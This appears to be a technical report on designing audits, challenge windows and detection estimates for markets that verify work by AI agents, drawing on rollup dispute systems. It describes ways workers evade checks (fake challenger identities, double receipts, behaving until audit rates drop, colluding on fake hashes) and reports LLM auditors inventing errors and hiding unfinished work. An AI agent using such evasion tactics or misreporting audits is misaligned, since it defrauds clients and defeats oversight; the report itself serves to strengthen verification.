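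Audits and voluntary challenges may also not be independent. Auditors and challengers who use the same test will miss the same fakes, so a worker who has found a way to fool one group has probably found a way to fool both. The cautious choice is to set the audit rate as if q were zero. Yao and colleagues are still right that there is no reason to exclude voluntary challenges, which cost the system no fees and may catch a worker whom someone has a particular reason to suspect.

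### Paying challengers to stay awake

Several designs try to make checking worthwhile even when every worker is honest. On randomly chosen tasks, TrueBit makes the worker submit a false answer and pays a jackpot to whoever finds it. Mamageishvili and Felten point out that, by the formula for x, challengers would always check if the protocol's designer posted false claims at a rate above C/(R + H). With a $25 reward, more than 16% of the labelling claims would have to be planted errors, but just over 0.1% would be enough with a $4,000 jackpot. Either way, the expected payout is at least $4 per claim.

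Landis sees two difficulties with deliberate mistakes. Someone has to cover the stakes lost on planted errors, and if only certain workers plant them, challengers may check only those workers. Landis also suggests hiding prizes in correct work, where only a proper check would find them. The average prize must at least cover the cost of the check, so this too would cost at least $4 per labelling claim.

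Attention challenges, an idea from Arbitrum's developers, test whether challengers are checking the work. In the version that Mamageishvili and Felten describe, the worker publishes a random number but withholds the result of the work. Each challenger computes a hash of that number, its own secret key and the correct result. If the hash falls below a set threshold, the challenger must post a short response. A challenger needs the result to find out whether it has to respond, so ignoring the work is risky. A challenger that fails to post a required response loses money. Half goes to the worker who reported the lapse, and the protocol destroys the other half.

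Conway and colleagues adopt a simpler form of the test for opML. They show that challengers always check if the probability of having to respond, multiplied by the penalty, exceeds the cost of a check. For the labelling job and a $50 penalty, that probability must be above 8%. In their example, a model run costs $0.001, the deposit is $1 and the response probability is 0.1%. They put the extra cost at "only" $0.002 per request, which is twice the cost of the run and excludes the challenger's re-run. Together, the work, the check and the test cost four times as much as the work alone.

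Lee (2025), in *Looking for Attention*, proposes the Randomized Attention Test for rollups. Each time the rollup's operator posts a new state, a smart contract may start a test and pick one registered checker at random. The posted state is a single hash made from two others, and the checker must supply those two within a time limit or pay a penalty. Diligence pays if the cost of checking is no more than the test probability times the penalty, divided by the number of checkers. Lee estimates the cost at $600 a month, or 13.9 cents per ten-minute period. With ten checkers and a penalty of $498, a test in 0.28% of periods is sufficient. Each checker would then face one about every 25 days. (Lee gives 75 days, a figure that matches a cost of $200 a month.)

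For the labelling job, the same penalty and number of checkers would require a test on 8% of claims, because each check costs $4. A checker might also do nothing until it is picked and then do the work, because the contract announces whom it has picked. This is difficult on a rollup if the time limit is short, since a checker that has fallen behind must first catch up on a long history. A labelling job has no such history, so a checker could run it on demand. Attention challenges don't have this weakness because the challenger needs the result to learn that it has been picked. Lee acknowledges that passing a test doesn't show a checker could win a dispute, and cites a misconfigured virtual machine at the Kroma rollup in 2024.

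*Proof of Diligence* (Sheng, Rana et al., 2024) uses rewards as well as penalties. Each checker, called a watchtower, re-executes a batch of transactions and computes a hash of all the intermediate states. Nobody has published that hash, so a watchtower that has it has probably done the work. The watchtower feeds the hash and a secret key into a function that works as a private lottery. Winners publish a proof and collect a bounty, and the other watchtowers check the proofs and earn a reward for exposing a false one. With ten equal watchtowers, each wins about one time in five, so the bounty must be more than five times the cost of the work. With 100, it must be at least 44 times the cost. If settling a dispute costs 100,000 times as much as checking a batch, each watchtower in the group of ten must also stake slightly more than the cost of the dispute.

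This design is vulnerable to collusion. If all the watchtowers agree to use the same made-up hash, their proofs match, nobody objects, and they collect bounties for no work. Sheng and colleagues find that this is a second equilibrium, and that the watchtowers prefer it. A smart contract could enforce the agreement by taking a deposit from every participant. The proposed remedy is to reward the first member who secretly reports the collusion. In the ten-watchtower example, the reward must exceed 120,000 times the cost of a check, and it works only if the others can't identify the informer. One watchtower might also compute the hash and sell it to the rest for less than it would cost them to compute it themselves.

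Their trial on a test network, with ten operators watching two rollups, showed that the software adds little load to a machine already following the rollup. It doesn't show that the incentives work, because it counted bounties instead of paying them and the contracts for settling disputes were not yet in place.

These designs suit rollups better than AI work, mainly because of cost. Mamageishvili and Felten calculate that the cheapest payment scheme that keeps a challenger checking pays the challenger, on average, about what the checking costs. Having one challenger check every labelling claim would therefore cost at least $4 per claim, and having ten would cost $40 on a job that pays $10. Sheng and colleagues estimate that re-executing a batch of about 200 rollup transactions costs 0.6 cents, so a rollup can afford ten watchtowers. A random audit would be cheaper for the labelling job, because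 it would pay for checks on only 5.6% of claims, chosen at random.

Attention challenges and Proof of Diligence also need every honest checker to get exactly the same result, since a hash changes completely if one digit differs. opML ensures this by standardizing the arithmetic. Ordinary graphics processors don't guarantee identical results, and two people reviewing a code patch won't write identical reviews. Of these methods, only planted errors also work for open-ended tasks, and only if challengers can't tell the planted claims from real ones.

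### When the cheat claims the reward

A worker can challenge its own false claim under another name. If the whole bond went to the challenger, the worker would get it back, so many designs destroy part of it. If half of a $50 bond is destroyed, a worker who is caught loses at least $25 of the bond and its $10 pay, even if it collects the entire reward itself. Its real loss could then be $35 instead of $60, which raises the break-even chance of exposure from 5% to 8.6%.

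Sharing the reward among several challengers creates another problem, because the worker can pose as challengers and claim shares. If an honest challenger exposes the labels and the worker immediately files six disputes under other names, an equal split of $25 gives the honest challenger $3.57, less than the $4 it spent on checking. The coordinator could guarantee every successful challenger its costs, but then the worker could file under 15 names and collect $60, as much as it stood to lose. If names are free and the coordinator can't tell which challengers belong to the worker, no finite bond can both guarantee every honest challenger full compensation and keep the attack expensive. A random audit is less vulnerable because the system chooses the auditor and agrees on the fee before anyone knows whether the claim is false.

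### Audits that cannot slash

EigenAI's light audits can't slash a worker's bond, so they deter cheating only if other people act on the results. If r is the probability that somebody files a challenge after a failed light audit, the worker's expected loss is p × d × r × L. For the labelling job, the audit rate would have to be 5.6% if a challenge always followed and 11.1% if one followed half the time. If nobody filed a challenge, light audits could still damage a worker's reputation but wouldn't put its bond at risk.

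There is some reason to expect r to be high. A $4 check is worthwhile only if the challenger believes the claim has more than a 16% chance of being false. EigenAI's inferences are supposed to be reproducible byte for byte, so a published mismatch would raise that chance well above 16%. The light audit would also have covered the cost of searching for suspect claims, which volunteers can't afford. But this works only if the nodes actually re-run the inference, instead of reporting a match to save effort, and publish any mismatch before the window closes. The coordinator could remove the dependence on volunteers by automatically opening a full challenge whenever a light audit fails.

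## How long should the challenge window be?

The challenge window must leave enough time for someone to find a false claim and act on it before the coordinator releases the money, but every extra day delays payment to honest workers.

### A timetable for a coding task

Challengers can't check an agent's patch for a software library without the code, its dependencies and the test environment. A worker who published only the hash could therefore let the challenge window run out while challengers had nothing to examine. Rollups face a similar risk. *Accountable Safety for Rollups* (Tas, Adler and colleagues, 2022) describes how an attacker can trick users who don't download the underlying data into accepting transactions from blocks whose contents are unavailable. The paper's remedy is for users to request random pieces of each block. A coordinator for coding tasks can instead start the window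 once it has made the files public.

The audit draw then adds a short wait, because Lin and Zhang use a public random number that appears only after the deadline for recording finished jobs. After the draw, the auditor has to rebuild the software, run the tests and read the patch. The table gives one plausible set of times and their total.

| Step | Time allowed | Total so far |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinator publishes the files and test environment | 2 hours | 2 hours |
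| Random draw selects claims to audit | 1 hour | 3 hours |
| Auditor or challenger rebuilds, tests and reviews the patch | 24 hours | 27 hours |
| Margin for outages and absent checkers | 24 hours | 51 hours |
| If someone files a dispute, a judge hears both sides and rules | 24 hours | 75 hours |
| Loser decides whether to appeal | 24 hours | 99 hours |
| Second judge gives a final ruling | 24 hours | 123 hours |

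An undisputed patch becomes final after 51 hours (just over two days), and one whose dispute goes to appeal becomes final after 123 hours (just over five days). The challenge window needs to include only the first 51 hours, because a dispute freezes the money until the judges finish. A 123-hour window would make every honest worker wait longer to allow time for a dispute that rarely happens.

The one-day margin follows a calculation by Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, in *I think it's ok to allow stage 1 rollups shorter withdrawal windows*. Even if the only person checking sleeps for eight hours and wakes to an outage as long as Ethereum's worst, a split in 2016 that took about 12 hours to resolve, four hours remain to file a challenge. Pingoru's *Base Mainnet Withdrawal Delay* (2026) records a longer failure, a hardware fault that held up withdrawals from Base, a rollup started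 by the exchange Coinbase, for 35 hours, although it stopped only new claims and not challenges. If human reviewers take weekends off, a patch submitted on a Friday evening needs a window two days longer.

### Where seven days came from

Optimistic rollups settled on a window of about seven days. *Shades of Finality and Layer 2 Scaling* (2022) explains the delay by the time checkers need to re-execute transactions and file a challenge, so the right length depends partly on how much computation a batch can contain. Others have assumed that the window has to cover the many moves of a dispute game. L2BEAT's *Optimistic rollups, the challenge period and strong censorship attacks* calls this the biggest misconception about challenge periods. (L2BEAT is an organisation that rates the security of rollups.)

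According to L2BEAT, the seven days protect against an attack on Ethereum itself. The moves in a rollup's dispute are Ethereum transactions, so anyone who controls more than half of the money staked on Ethereum can keep an honest challenger's moves off the chain until time runs out. A false claim then releases other people's funds. The only remedy is a fork, in which the remaining participants switch to a version of the chain that excludes the attackers. L2BEAT allows one day to detect the censorship, five to organise the fork and one to complete the dispute.

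This timetable is a reconstruction, since L2BEAT knows of no precise earlier discussion of how the community would respond. Buterin finds it reasonable because Ethereum's fastest emergency fork, in 2016, took six days. Someone replying to L2BEAT noted that another fork that year, after the theft from an investment fund called the DAO, took nearly a month.

Little of this applies to the labelling job if a company acts as coordinator, because no attack on Ethereum can stop a challenger from contacting the company. A market that settles on Ethereum faces the risk, but it can't count on a fork to rescue it. In the replies to Buterin, one sceptic doubted that the community would fork Ethereum to rescue a rollup holding $20 million, and a market in $10 jobs would hold far less. The seven-day convention is therefore a poor starting point for agent work, though some operators have adopted it. BeeNet,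 the inference network that Lin and Zhang describe, holds earnings for seven days, according to its operator.

### Bounding disputes and shortening the window

Most rollups with multi-round disputes time them with chess clocks, so each side's time runs only during its own turn. An attacker can exploit this by briefly censoring each of the honest side's moves. L2BEAT's example has about 70 moves, 35 of them by the honest side. Delaying each honest move by about five hours would use up a seven-day clock.

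Attackers can also delay settlement by starting disputes they expect to lose. Arbitrum's *A gentle introduction* describes a delay attack in which an attacker opens as many disputes as they can afford to lose bonds on, and the system must resolve them one by one. Arbitrum used to limit this risk by letting only approved parties take part. Its newer dispute protocol, BoLD (Bounded Liquidity Delay), caps the total delay, so a chain can let anyone take part. According to *Activate Arbitrum BoLD*, a proposal on the voting site Tally, settling a disputed claim takes at most two periods of about 6.4 days each, plus two days in which a security council can intervene and a little computing time. The total is about 15 days. BoLD doesn't shorten the wait for undisputed claims, which is still about 6.4 days on the main Arbitrum chain.

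Other proposals would shorten that ordinary wait. Felten (2023), in *Reducing challenge times in rollups*, proposed a smart contract that checks for signs of censorship and lets claims through early if it finds none. Censoring honest block producers leaves empty slots in the chain, so in the version L2BEAT describes, the contract would flag possible censorship if more than 34 of 688 consecutive slots (a little over two hours) were empty. An attacker could wait until it knew that it controlled the next 64 slots before attacking. L2BEAT reports that the developers abandoned the idea in 2024 because of a weakness.

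Buterin proposed a window of one to two days for rollups that already trust a security council, with a switch that lets any council member extend it to seven days. He conceded that one day is too short for a new challenger to set up the software and trust it enough to risk a large deposit. Critics replied that shorter windows would reduce the pressure on these rollups to stop depending on their councils. Another respondent suggested letting only 1% of a rollup's funds leave after one day and holding the rest for the full week.

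L2BEAT's *Stage 1 update* has since reduced its minimum for such rollups from seven days to five, though L2BEAT still requires seven for rollups that claim to be safe without a council. Four of the five days allow for network failures, and one allows for a bidding war in which an attacker bribes block producers to leave out a challenge. *Economic Censorship Games in Fraud Proofs* (2025), from Offchain Labs, analyses this bidding war. In L2BEAT's simplified version, the attacker must at least match the challenger's fee in every block, and a day has 7,200 blocks. A challenger who offers $14 million therefore forces the attacker to spend about $100 billion to block the challenge for a day. Similarly, an offer of one cent would make censorship cost $72 a day, more than the $60 the labelling worker stands to lose.

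Base cut its standard window from seven days to five in mid-2026. Base's *Proof System* describes a one-day route for claims backed by both sealed hardware and a zero-knowledge proof, but The Block's *Base targets June 25 mainnet launch for Beryl upgrade* (2026) reports that this route is little used because the proofs are expensive. A window of any length may fail if challengers run out of money. Base says that under its old system, an attacker could file so many false claims that challengers couldn't fund every dispute, and one of the claims could then become final.

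Agent markets could borrow two of these ideas. They could keep the window short by default and extend it as soon as anyone files a challenge, and they could set longer windows for claims that put more money at risk.

### What a longer window buys

A longer window gives volunteers more time to come across a false claim. Suppose they arrive at a constant rate a, so that a false claim nobody has yet exposed faces the same risk each day. The challenge probability is then

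q = 1 − e^(−aW)

If the rate is 1% a day, a seven-day window gives q = 6.8% and a two-day window gives 2.0%. The seven-day window exceeds the labelling job's 5% threshold without audits. With the two-day window, audits have to supply most of the deterrence, and combining the two probabilities as before gives a required audit rate of about 3.4%.

The weak assumption is that the rate stays at 1% when fraud is rare. Because of the verifier's dilemma, the rate would probably fall towards zero just when the designer was relying on it. Shi and Joo acknowledge a version of this problem when they say that challengers may not look at obscure tasks if they think errors are very unlikely. They suggest paying some challengers to investigate regardless of expected profit, which amounts to an audit.

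The rate also probably varies from day to day. A client who checks the labels probably does so when first using them, so the seventh day would add much less than the first. A challenger who arrives an hour before the deadline may not have time to finish the check.

### The price of waiting

Locking up the labelling worker's $60 for seven days at 10% annual interest costs about 12 cents, or 2% of the profit from honest work. The table adds this locking cost to the cost of the audits needed at each window length, but leaves out what volunteers spend on their own checks.

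| Window | Volunteers expose a false claim | Audit rate needed | Audits and interest per claim | Same cost if nobody volunteers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 1.0% | 4.5% | 20 cents | 24 cents |
| 2 days | 2.0% | 3.4% | 17 cents | 26 cents |
| 5 days | 4.9% | 0.1% | 9 cents | 30 cents |
| 7 days | 6.8% | None | 12 cents | 34 cents |

If volunteers arrive at 1% a day, a window of about five days is cheapest. If none arrive, the audit rate has to be 5.6% however long the window is, and each extra day only adds interest. A designer who cautiously sets q to zero should therefore choose the shortest window that leaves time for an audit and a margin for outages.

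For a worker that is short of money, a long window costs more than interest, because money locked in bonds can't back new claims. An agent with $1,000 for bonds can have 20 labelling claims open at once. It can complete ten jobs a day and earn $60 with a two-day window, but fewer than three a day, for about $17, with a seven-day window. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (2026) advises agents that move money between chains to plan their capital around the delay.

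Some firms advance money to rollup users during the window. In a reply to Buterin, an operator of the Across bridge estimated that these firms charge 2% or more to lock up their funds for seven days when money is flowing heavily out of a rollup. He expected about 0.25% for one day and 0.02% for one hour. Seven days' interest at 10% a year is 0.19%, so most of the 2% compensates the firms for being unable to do other business that week. At 2%, locking $60 would cost $1.20, a fifth of the labelling worker's profit. These are one operator's estimates for unusual conditions, and he was arguing for shorter windows. Another operator expected that cutting the window from seven days to one would reduce ordinary fees by only 20–30%, and thought the large savings would come from cutting it to a few hours.

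### When withheld pay serves as the deposit

A longer window can also raise the penalty if, as in Lin and Zhang's Open Inference Market, a worker caught cheating loses all of its unsettled pay. A worker who completes λ jobs a day at a pay of r each has r × λ × W dollars unsettled once it has been working for longer than the window. If it posts no bond, this is its whole loss if caught. Putting it into the deterrence inequality gives p × d × r × λ × W ≥ g, or

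W ≥ g / (r × p × d × λ)

In Lin and Zhang's example, a worker does 2,000 jobs a day, the audit rate is 0.1% and the detection rate is 90%. If the gain from cheating is again the full price of a job, the window must be at least 0.56 days, or about 13 hours. They point out that a seven-day window would be more than ten times this minimum, so the market could audit less, admit slower workers or allow time for human review.

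For labelling, a worker that does 20 jobs a day needs a window of at least 1.7 days at an audit rate of 1%. A worker that does one job a day needs 33 days, so it would do better to post a bond. The formula doesn't cover a worker's first days, when the worker has little unsettled pay to lose. The window must also be long enough for an audit to finish, even if the formula allows a shorter one.

### Results already in use

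If a client trains a model on false labels on the first day, slashing the worker on the third doesn't repair the model.

Users of a rollup can often act early without much risk. *Shades of Finality* explains that once Ethereum has recorded the order of the transactions, the correct outcome is fixed, and anyone can learn it before the window closes by re-executing them. A client could likewise re-run the labelling job for $4, but that would defeat the purpose of optimistic verification. If the work is open-ended, a client can't learn the correct outcome early by re-running it.

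In Shi and Joo's *Operator*, a maintainer merges a code patch only after the window has closed. This protects the software's users, but it keeps challengers from finding faults that appear only in ordinary use. If the patch fixes a security hole, waiting also gives attackers two more days to exploit the hole. The maintainer could instead merge at once and remove the patch if a challenge succeeds. That works if the patch makes a function slow, but not if it leaks passwords.

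*Optimistic TEE-Rollups* (Chan, Ding and colleagues, 2025) describes a design that gives clients a provisional answer in under a second, signed by sealed hardware, while the dispute window stays open. Chan and colleagues, who work for a company developing the design, say *opML*'s window is typically seven days and consider that unsuitable for agents that need immediate settlement. As a further safeguard, a smart contract selects at most about 1% of batches and requires a zero-knowledge proof for one inference from each. If one output in a batch of 100 is false, the chance of checking it is only 0.01%. A worker who faked the whole batch would face a 1% chance of being checked, still well below the 5% that the labelling job requires. The design therefore depends on its hardware and on volunteers, whom Chan and colleagues expect to catch nearly all fraud as long as someone is watching.

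### Subcontractors and appeals

Agents often pass parts of a task to other agents. Suppose three agents work in sequence, each taking one day, and each claim has a two-day challenge window. If every agent waits for the previous claim to become final, the client gets a final result after nine days. If they pass on their work immediately, the client has a provisional result after three days and a final one after five.

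The faster arrangement puts the later agents at risk. The first agent's window would close on day three, just as the last agent delivered. A challenger who then found an error in the first agent's work could have the last agent slashed after the first had already been paid. To prevent this, the first agent's window has to last four days and the second's three, plus a little time to pass the dispute back down the chain. An agent that hires subcontractors should insist that their money stays locked longer than its own.

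Delays can also multiply when one system settles its disputes on another. According to L2BEAT's documentation, Arbitrum's operator could once hold back any transaction for up to 24 hours, including each move in a dispute on a rollup built on top of Arbitrum. L2BEAT estimated that a dispute took around 60 moves, so these rollups would have needed a window of at least 60 days, rather than seven, to be safe. Arbitrum has since added a mechanism that limits this kind of censorship.

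Appeals have a similar effect. Each ruling in Operator opens a new challenge window, so a dispute ends only when a window closes without a challenge. With the times assumed for the coding task, a dispute with one ruling and no appeal would end after 99 hours, and each appeal would add 48 hours. Three appeals would keep the money locked for about ten days.

Shi and Joo let the cost of a challenge change from round to round. If the first challenge costs $4 and the cost doubles each time, the fifth costs $64. No rational challenger would spend that to win a $50 bond, so a wrong ruling would then stand unless the bonds had grown too. Shi and Joo say that exposing an error must remain worthwhile at every round, but their formula adds the rounds together, so a large surplus in the first could offset a loss in the fifth. A designer has to check each round separately, and should also set a maximum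 number of rounds in advance so that the worker knows the longest its money can be locked.

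## How can the audit and detection probabilities be estimated?

An announced audit rate of 5.56% may not be enough to protect the labelling market, because the coordinator may carry out fewer audits than it announced, auditors may miss fakes, and workers may not believe the announcement. The table gives possible figures for a market where all three happen and nobody checks voluntarily.

| Probability | Example | How to find it |
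|---|---|---|
| Announced audit rate | 5.56% | Read the published rules |
| Audit rate carried out | 4.8% | Recompute the random draw and count the verdicts |
| Chance that a false claim is caught | 4.1% | Multiply the rate carried out by d (here 85%), which planted errors can estimate |
| Chance of being caught that the worker believes in | 1.4% | Ask workers, or work it out from the audits they have seen |

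Cheating is profitable in this market because it takes a 5% chance of exposure to deter cheating on the labelling job, and the real chance is 4.1%. Each fake earns the worker 55 cents more on average than honest work. But a worker decides whether to cheat based on what it believes the chance of exposure is, and this worker expects to gain $2.15 per fake.

### A draw that anyone can check

Lin and Zhang's public random draw lets outsiders verify which claims the coordinator should have audited. When a worker finishes a job, the worker and the market's gateway, which hands out the jobs, both sign a receipt recording the job, a hash of the output and the amount due. The random value appears after the deadline for logging receipts. Anyone can then hash the receipt together with this value, read the 256-bit result as a whole number and divide it by 2^256. The resulting fraction is equally likely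 to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and the rule selects the claim if the fraction is below the audit probability p. For example, if p is 0.0556, the coordinator should audit a claim whose fraction is 0.031 but not one whose fraction is 0.412.

The gateway has to name the round of public randomness before it hands out the job, so that it can't wait for a convenient value. The value must also come from a source that neither the worker nor the coordinator can influence. In *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party*, Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff (2026) use drand, a network of independent operators that jointly publishes a random value every three seconds. They reject Ethereum's built-in randomness because the participants who propose the last blocks in each cycle can bias it. Lee accepts a similar weakness in the randomized attention test, arguing that suppressing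 a test doesn't help a fraudulent operator. Suppressing an audit would help a cheating worker, so an audit draw needs a source without that weakness.

Karamuk and Glinka's team designed their protocol for someone who must reveal a random sample of a private dataset, such as the questions in a secret AI benchmark. The holder registers hashes of all the items with several independent servers, and a random value published shortly afterwards determines the sample. The team worried mainly that a holder could register several versions of the same data and show only the one with the most favourable sample. If ten of 1,000 items are bad and the sample is 10%, the holder escapes detection 35% of the time with one draw and 88% of the time with five. The same trick would almost completely defeat the labelling audits, because a worker who could log two versions of a receipt and keep whichever one the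 draw missed would be audited only if the draw selected both, which happens 0.3% of the time.

The remedy is to agree on a name for each dataset in advance and let each server register only one version under that name. The auditor then asks the servers what they hold, so the holder can't abandon a bad draw and start again. A labelling market could do the same by accepting one receipt per job number. Karamuk and colleagues also count a selected item as a failure if the holder doesn't produce it, since otherwise a holder could avoid failures by withholding bad items.

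None of this helps if a claim is missing from the set that audits are drawn from. Karamuk and colleagues acknowledge that sampling a registered set can't show that the set is complete. In Lin and Zhang's market, a job without a receipt goes to a dispute or a refund instead of being treated as a paid job that wasn't selected for audit. A client can enforce this by releasing payment only when the job has a logged receipt.

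### Counting the audits

A checkable draw shows which claims the coordinator should have audited, but not whether anyone audited them. The coordinator therefore has to publish a verdict for every selected claim. If the draw itself is private, outsiders can still compare the number of verdicts with the announced rate. At 5.56%, 10,000 claims should produce about 556 audits, with a standard deviation of

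√(10,000 × 0.0556 × 0.9444) ≈ 23

A count of 480 is more than three standard deviations below the expected count. Fewer than one in 2,000 honest draws would produce a count that low, so the coordinator is almost certainly auditing too little.

The test is much weaker for small numbers of claims. A worker with 100 claims should have about 5.6 audits, give or take 2.3, so a coordinator could halve that worker's audit rate without producing a suspicious count. A total can also hide favouritism, because if all 76 missing audits were of one large worker's claims, that worker might face no audits while everyone else faced the announced rate. A recomputable draw avoids both problems because outsiders can check it claim by claim.

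### Measuring detection with planted errors

The coordinator can estimate the detection probability d by mixing planted errors into the auditors' queue and counting how many they catch. Real audits can't give d directly, because nobody knows how many false claims the auditors passed as honest.

Suppose auditors catch 170 of 200 planted errors. The estimate of d is then 85%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 79% to 89% (by Wilson's method). The 90% assumed so far would be slightly too optimistic. At 85%, the break-even audit rate rises from 5.6% to 5.9%.

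A cautious designer puts the lower end of the interval into the deterrence inequality, which gives an audit rate of 6.3%. If d is really 85%, the extra audits waste about 2 cents per claim. If the designer chooses 5.9% and d is really 79%, the chance of exposure is only 4.6% and every fake is profitable. With a smaller test that catches 17 of 20 planted errors, the estimate is still 85%, but the interval runs from 64% to 95%, and the lower end gives an audit rate of 7.8%. At $4 per audit, the larger test costs $800 and the smaller one $80.

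The designer also has to decide what counts as a detection. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026), which describes AI agents for scientific research, tests auditors on claims from the agents' work, some of which have been deliberately corrupted. An auditor can label a claim "supported", "misrepresented" or "uncertain", and only "misrepresented" counts as a detection. The same rule suits optimistic verification, because a coordinator can't slash a bond on a verdict of "uncertain".

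### Planted errors must look like real cheating

The confidence interval accounts for sampling error, but not for planted errors being easier to spot than real ones. Parekh, Ravinder and colleagues (2026), in *When Auditors Fabricate*, planted 450 errors in 150 academic papers and asked a large language model (LLM) to find them. In the evaluations it completed, the LLM found 75% of the absurd insertions but only 50% of the sentences whose meaning had been reversed. For the labelling job, a designer who tested auditors with absurd errors would set the audit rate at 6.7%. If real errors are as hard to find as the reversed sentences, that rate gives only a 3.3% chance of exposure, and the designer would need to audit 10% of the work to deter cheating.

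Workload mattered even more. Parekh and colleagues report that the model found 50% of the errors in single documents and 2.8% in large batches. With large batches, it invented errors, including a "telepathic squirrel" that was in none of the papers, and didn't report that it had failed to finish. If auditors performed that badly on the labelling job, auditing every claim would not deter cheating. A coordinator therefore has to measure detection by planting errors in the auditors' ordinary queue while they work at their usual pace.

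The result also depends on who is auditing. *From Prose to Properties* (2026) compares ways of checking research claims against recorded evidence. A program with fixed rules detected all 553 seeded faults. A language model given the same evidence detected 342 (62%), and one that also had a calculator detected 319 (58%). At those two rates, the labelling job would need audit rates of 8.1% and 8.7%. An estimate of d for one auditor shouldn't be used for another, and the program's perfect score applies only to the kinds of faults it was tested on. Lin and Zhang propose publishing d separately for each model and type of hardware.

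Detections need to be counted separately for each kind of cheating, because a worker will use the kind that auditors are worst at spotting. Suppose the 200 planted errors include 50 of each of four kinds, and the auditors catch 50, 48, 45 and 27. The total is still 170, but d for the last kind is only 54%, so the audit rate has to be 9.3%, or 12.4% if d is at the lower end of its interval.

Auditors must not be able to tell which claims are planted. *CrossAudit* (2026), which proposes that AI models from different companies audit one another's scientific work, reports a trial with 43 defects planted in 20 submissions, mixed with ten clean ones. The designers published a hash of the answer key at the start, which could prove that the key hadn't changed but not that nobody had seen it. A file-exclusion rule with the wrong path had undermined the key's secrecy, and anyone could have reconstructed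 the key from the public program that generated the defects. An auditor from another company pointed this out, and the designers withdrew their claim that the trial was blind.

### Why dispute counts don't reveal q

The number of successful disputes isn't enough to estimate q, because q also depends on how many false claims nobody noticed. If challengers expose five false labelling claims in a month, they may have caught all five that were made or five out of 500, so q could be 100% or 1%. A fall in disputes is also ambiguous, because it could mean less cheating or less checking.

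Random audits can be used to estimate q, the probability that challengers flag a false claim before the window closes. The method is capture-recapture, which biologists use to estimate the size of an animal population by marking some animals, releasing them, and seeing what share of a later catch is marked. Here, challengers mark false claims by flagging them, and the audits are the later catch. Suppose random audits find 20 false claims, and challengers had independently flagged five of them before the window closed. The estimate of q is 5/20, or 25%. With only 20 claims, the 95% interval is wide, from 11% to 47%.

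This works only if the audit draw doesn't depend on disputes. Under *TAO*'s rule, a claim faces an audit or a voluntary challenge but never both, so the overlap would be zero whatever the value of q. The coordinator should also keep audit verdicts secret until the window closes, since challengers won't spend money on a claim that has already failed an audit. Keeping the verdict secret must not delay the freeze on the worker's money.

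The estimate is too high if auditors and challengers tend to find the same fakes. Suppose half of all fakes are crude and half are subtle, and both groups find every crude fake but no subtle ones. Challengers will then have flagged every fake the auditors find, so q appears to be 100% when it is really 50%. The coordinator can reduce this problem by using auditors whose methods differ from the challengers', but it can't work out how often both groups miss a fake just by comparing the fakes they find. A sound estimate can also go out of date, because the verifier's dilemma will lower q if cheating becomes rarer.

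### What clean audits say about fraud

If 556 random audits find no false claims, the true rate of false claims could still be above zero. Assuming auditors catch every false claim they check, a rate of x would produce 556 clean audits with probability (1 − x)^556. This probability falls to 5% when x is 0.54%, so 0.54% is the 95% upper bound on the rate. Dividing 3 by the number of audits gives approximately the same bound.

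Auditors who catch only 90% of false claims could have missed some, so the bound rises to 0.54%/0.9, or 0.60%. At a detection rate of 79%, the lower end of the estimate from the planted-error test, the bound would be 0.68%. To get it below 0.1% with a 90% detection rate, the market would need about 3,300 clean audits, which would cost roughly $13,000.

The same correction applies when audits do find fraud. If 556 audits find 20 false claims, the observed rate is 3.6%, and dividing by 0.9 gives an estimated fraud rate of 4%, or 400 claims in 10,000. This assumes that the 20 verdicts are correct, since false flags would inflate the estimate. If q is 25%, challengers should have exposed about 100 of the 400. If the number of successful disputes is very different, one of the estimates is probably wrong.

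A low bound on faking across the whole market doesn't rule out a high rate for any one worker. A worker who has submitted 324 claims will have had about 18 audits. If all 18 were clean, the worker could still be faking up to 17% of its claims.

### When some claims face more audits than others

These calculations assume that every claim has the same chance of an audit, but many systems vary the rate. In Lin and Zhang's market, the audit rate falls as a worker builds up unsettled pay, so newcomers are audited more often. If newcomers also cheat more often, the raw share of failed audits overstates fraud.

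The correction divides each group's count by its audit rate. Suppose newcomers submit 1,000 of 10,000 claims and established workers submit the other 9,000.

| Group | Claims | Audit rate | Audits | False claims found | Estimated false claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomers | 1,000 | 30% | 300 | 12 | 40 |
| Established workers | 9,000 | 2% | 180 | 1 | 50 |
| Total | 10,000 | | 480 | 13 | 90 |

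The raw rate is 13 out of 480, or 2.7%, but the weighted estimate is 90 out of 10,000, or 0.9%, before any correction for missed fakes. More than half of that estimate comes from a single audit. If that audit had found nothing, the estimate would have been 0.4%, and if one more like it had found a fake, it would have been 1.4%. *Don't Match the Noise* (2026), which studies how to correct measurement errors with an audited sample, also warns that very small audit probabilities produce large weights and unstable estimates.

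Weighting also requires knowing each claim's chance of selection. If a manager picks claims that look suspicious, that chance is unknown. The US tax authority, the IRS, avoids this problem by running two separate kinds of audit. According to *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (2022), its National Research Program audits a sample weighted to represent all taxpayers, to estimate how much tax goes unpaid, while its operational audits try to collect money from people who have underpaid. A labelling market could likewise reserve part of its budget for purely random audits and use only those to estimate fraud.

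Workers who know how the coordinator uses its estimates may also try to distort them. *Non-Monetary Mechanism Design without Priors* (Dai, Blanchard and Jaillet, 2025) studies a planner who repeatedly gives a resource to one of several agents and learns about them from their past reports. The agents can misreport now to influence later decisions, so the standard formulas for statistical error no longer hold. A labelling worker could similarly work honestly until its audit rate fell and then start to cheat. The earlier clean audits would be accurate but would no longer describe the worker's behaviour.

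### What the worker believes

A worker that doesn't trust the announced audit rate has to estimate it from experience, and a low rate gives it few audits to learn from. Suppose its initial belief about the rate is a Beta(1, 9) distribution, a standard way to describe uncertainty about a probability. The mean is 1/(1 + 9), or 10%. Each audit adds one to the first number, and each claim that passes without an audit adds one to the second. After 50 claims without an audit, the worker's estimate falls to 1/60, or 1.7%.

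If the true audit rate is 5.56%, about one worker in 17 will go 50 claims without an audit. If such a worker believes that auditors catch 85% of the fakes they check, its expected loss from a fake is 85 cents, compared with a gain of $3. An audit on the next claim would raise its estimate of the audit rate only to 3.3%, which is still too low to deter it. Just nine claims without an audit are enough to bring this worker's estimate below 5.56%, and 60% of new workers will go unaudited on their first nine claims.

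Publishing audit results for the whole market would help workers estimate the audit rate. A worker who could verify that 556 of the last 10,000 claims had been audited would estimate a rate very close to 5.56%, whatever had happened to its own claims. This is another reason to make the random selection of claims checkable.

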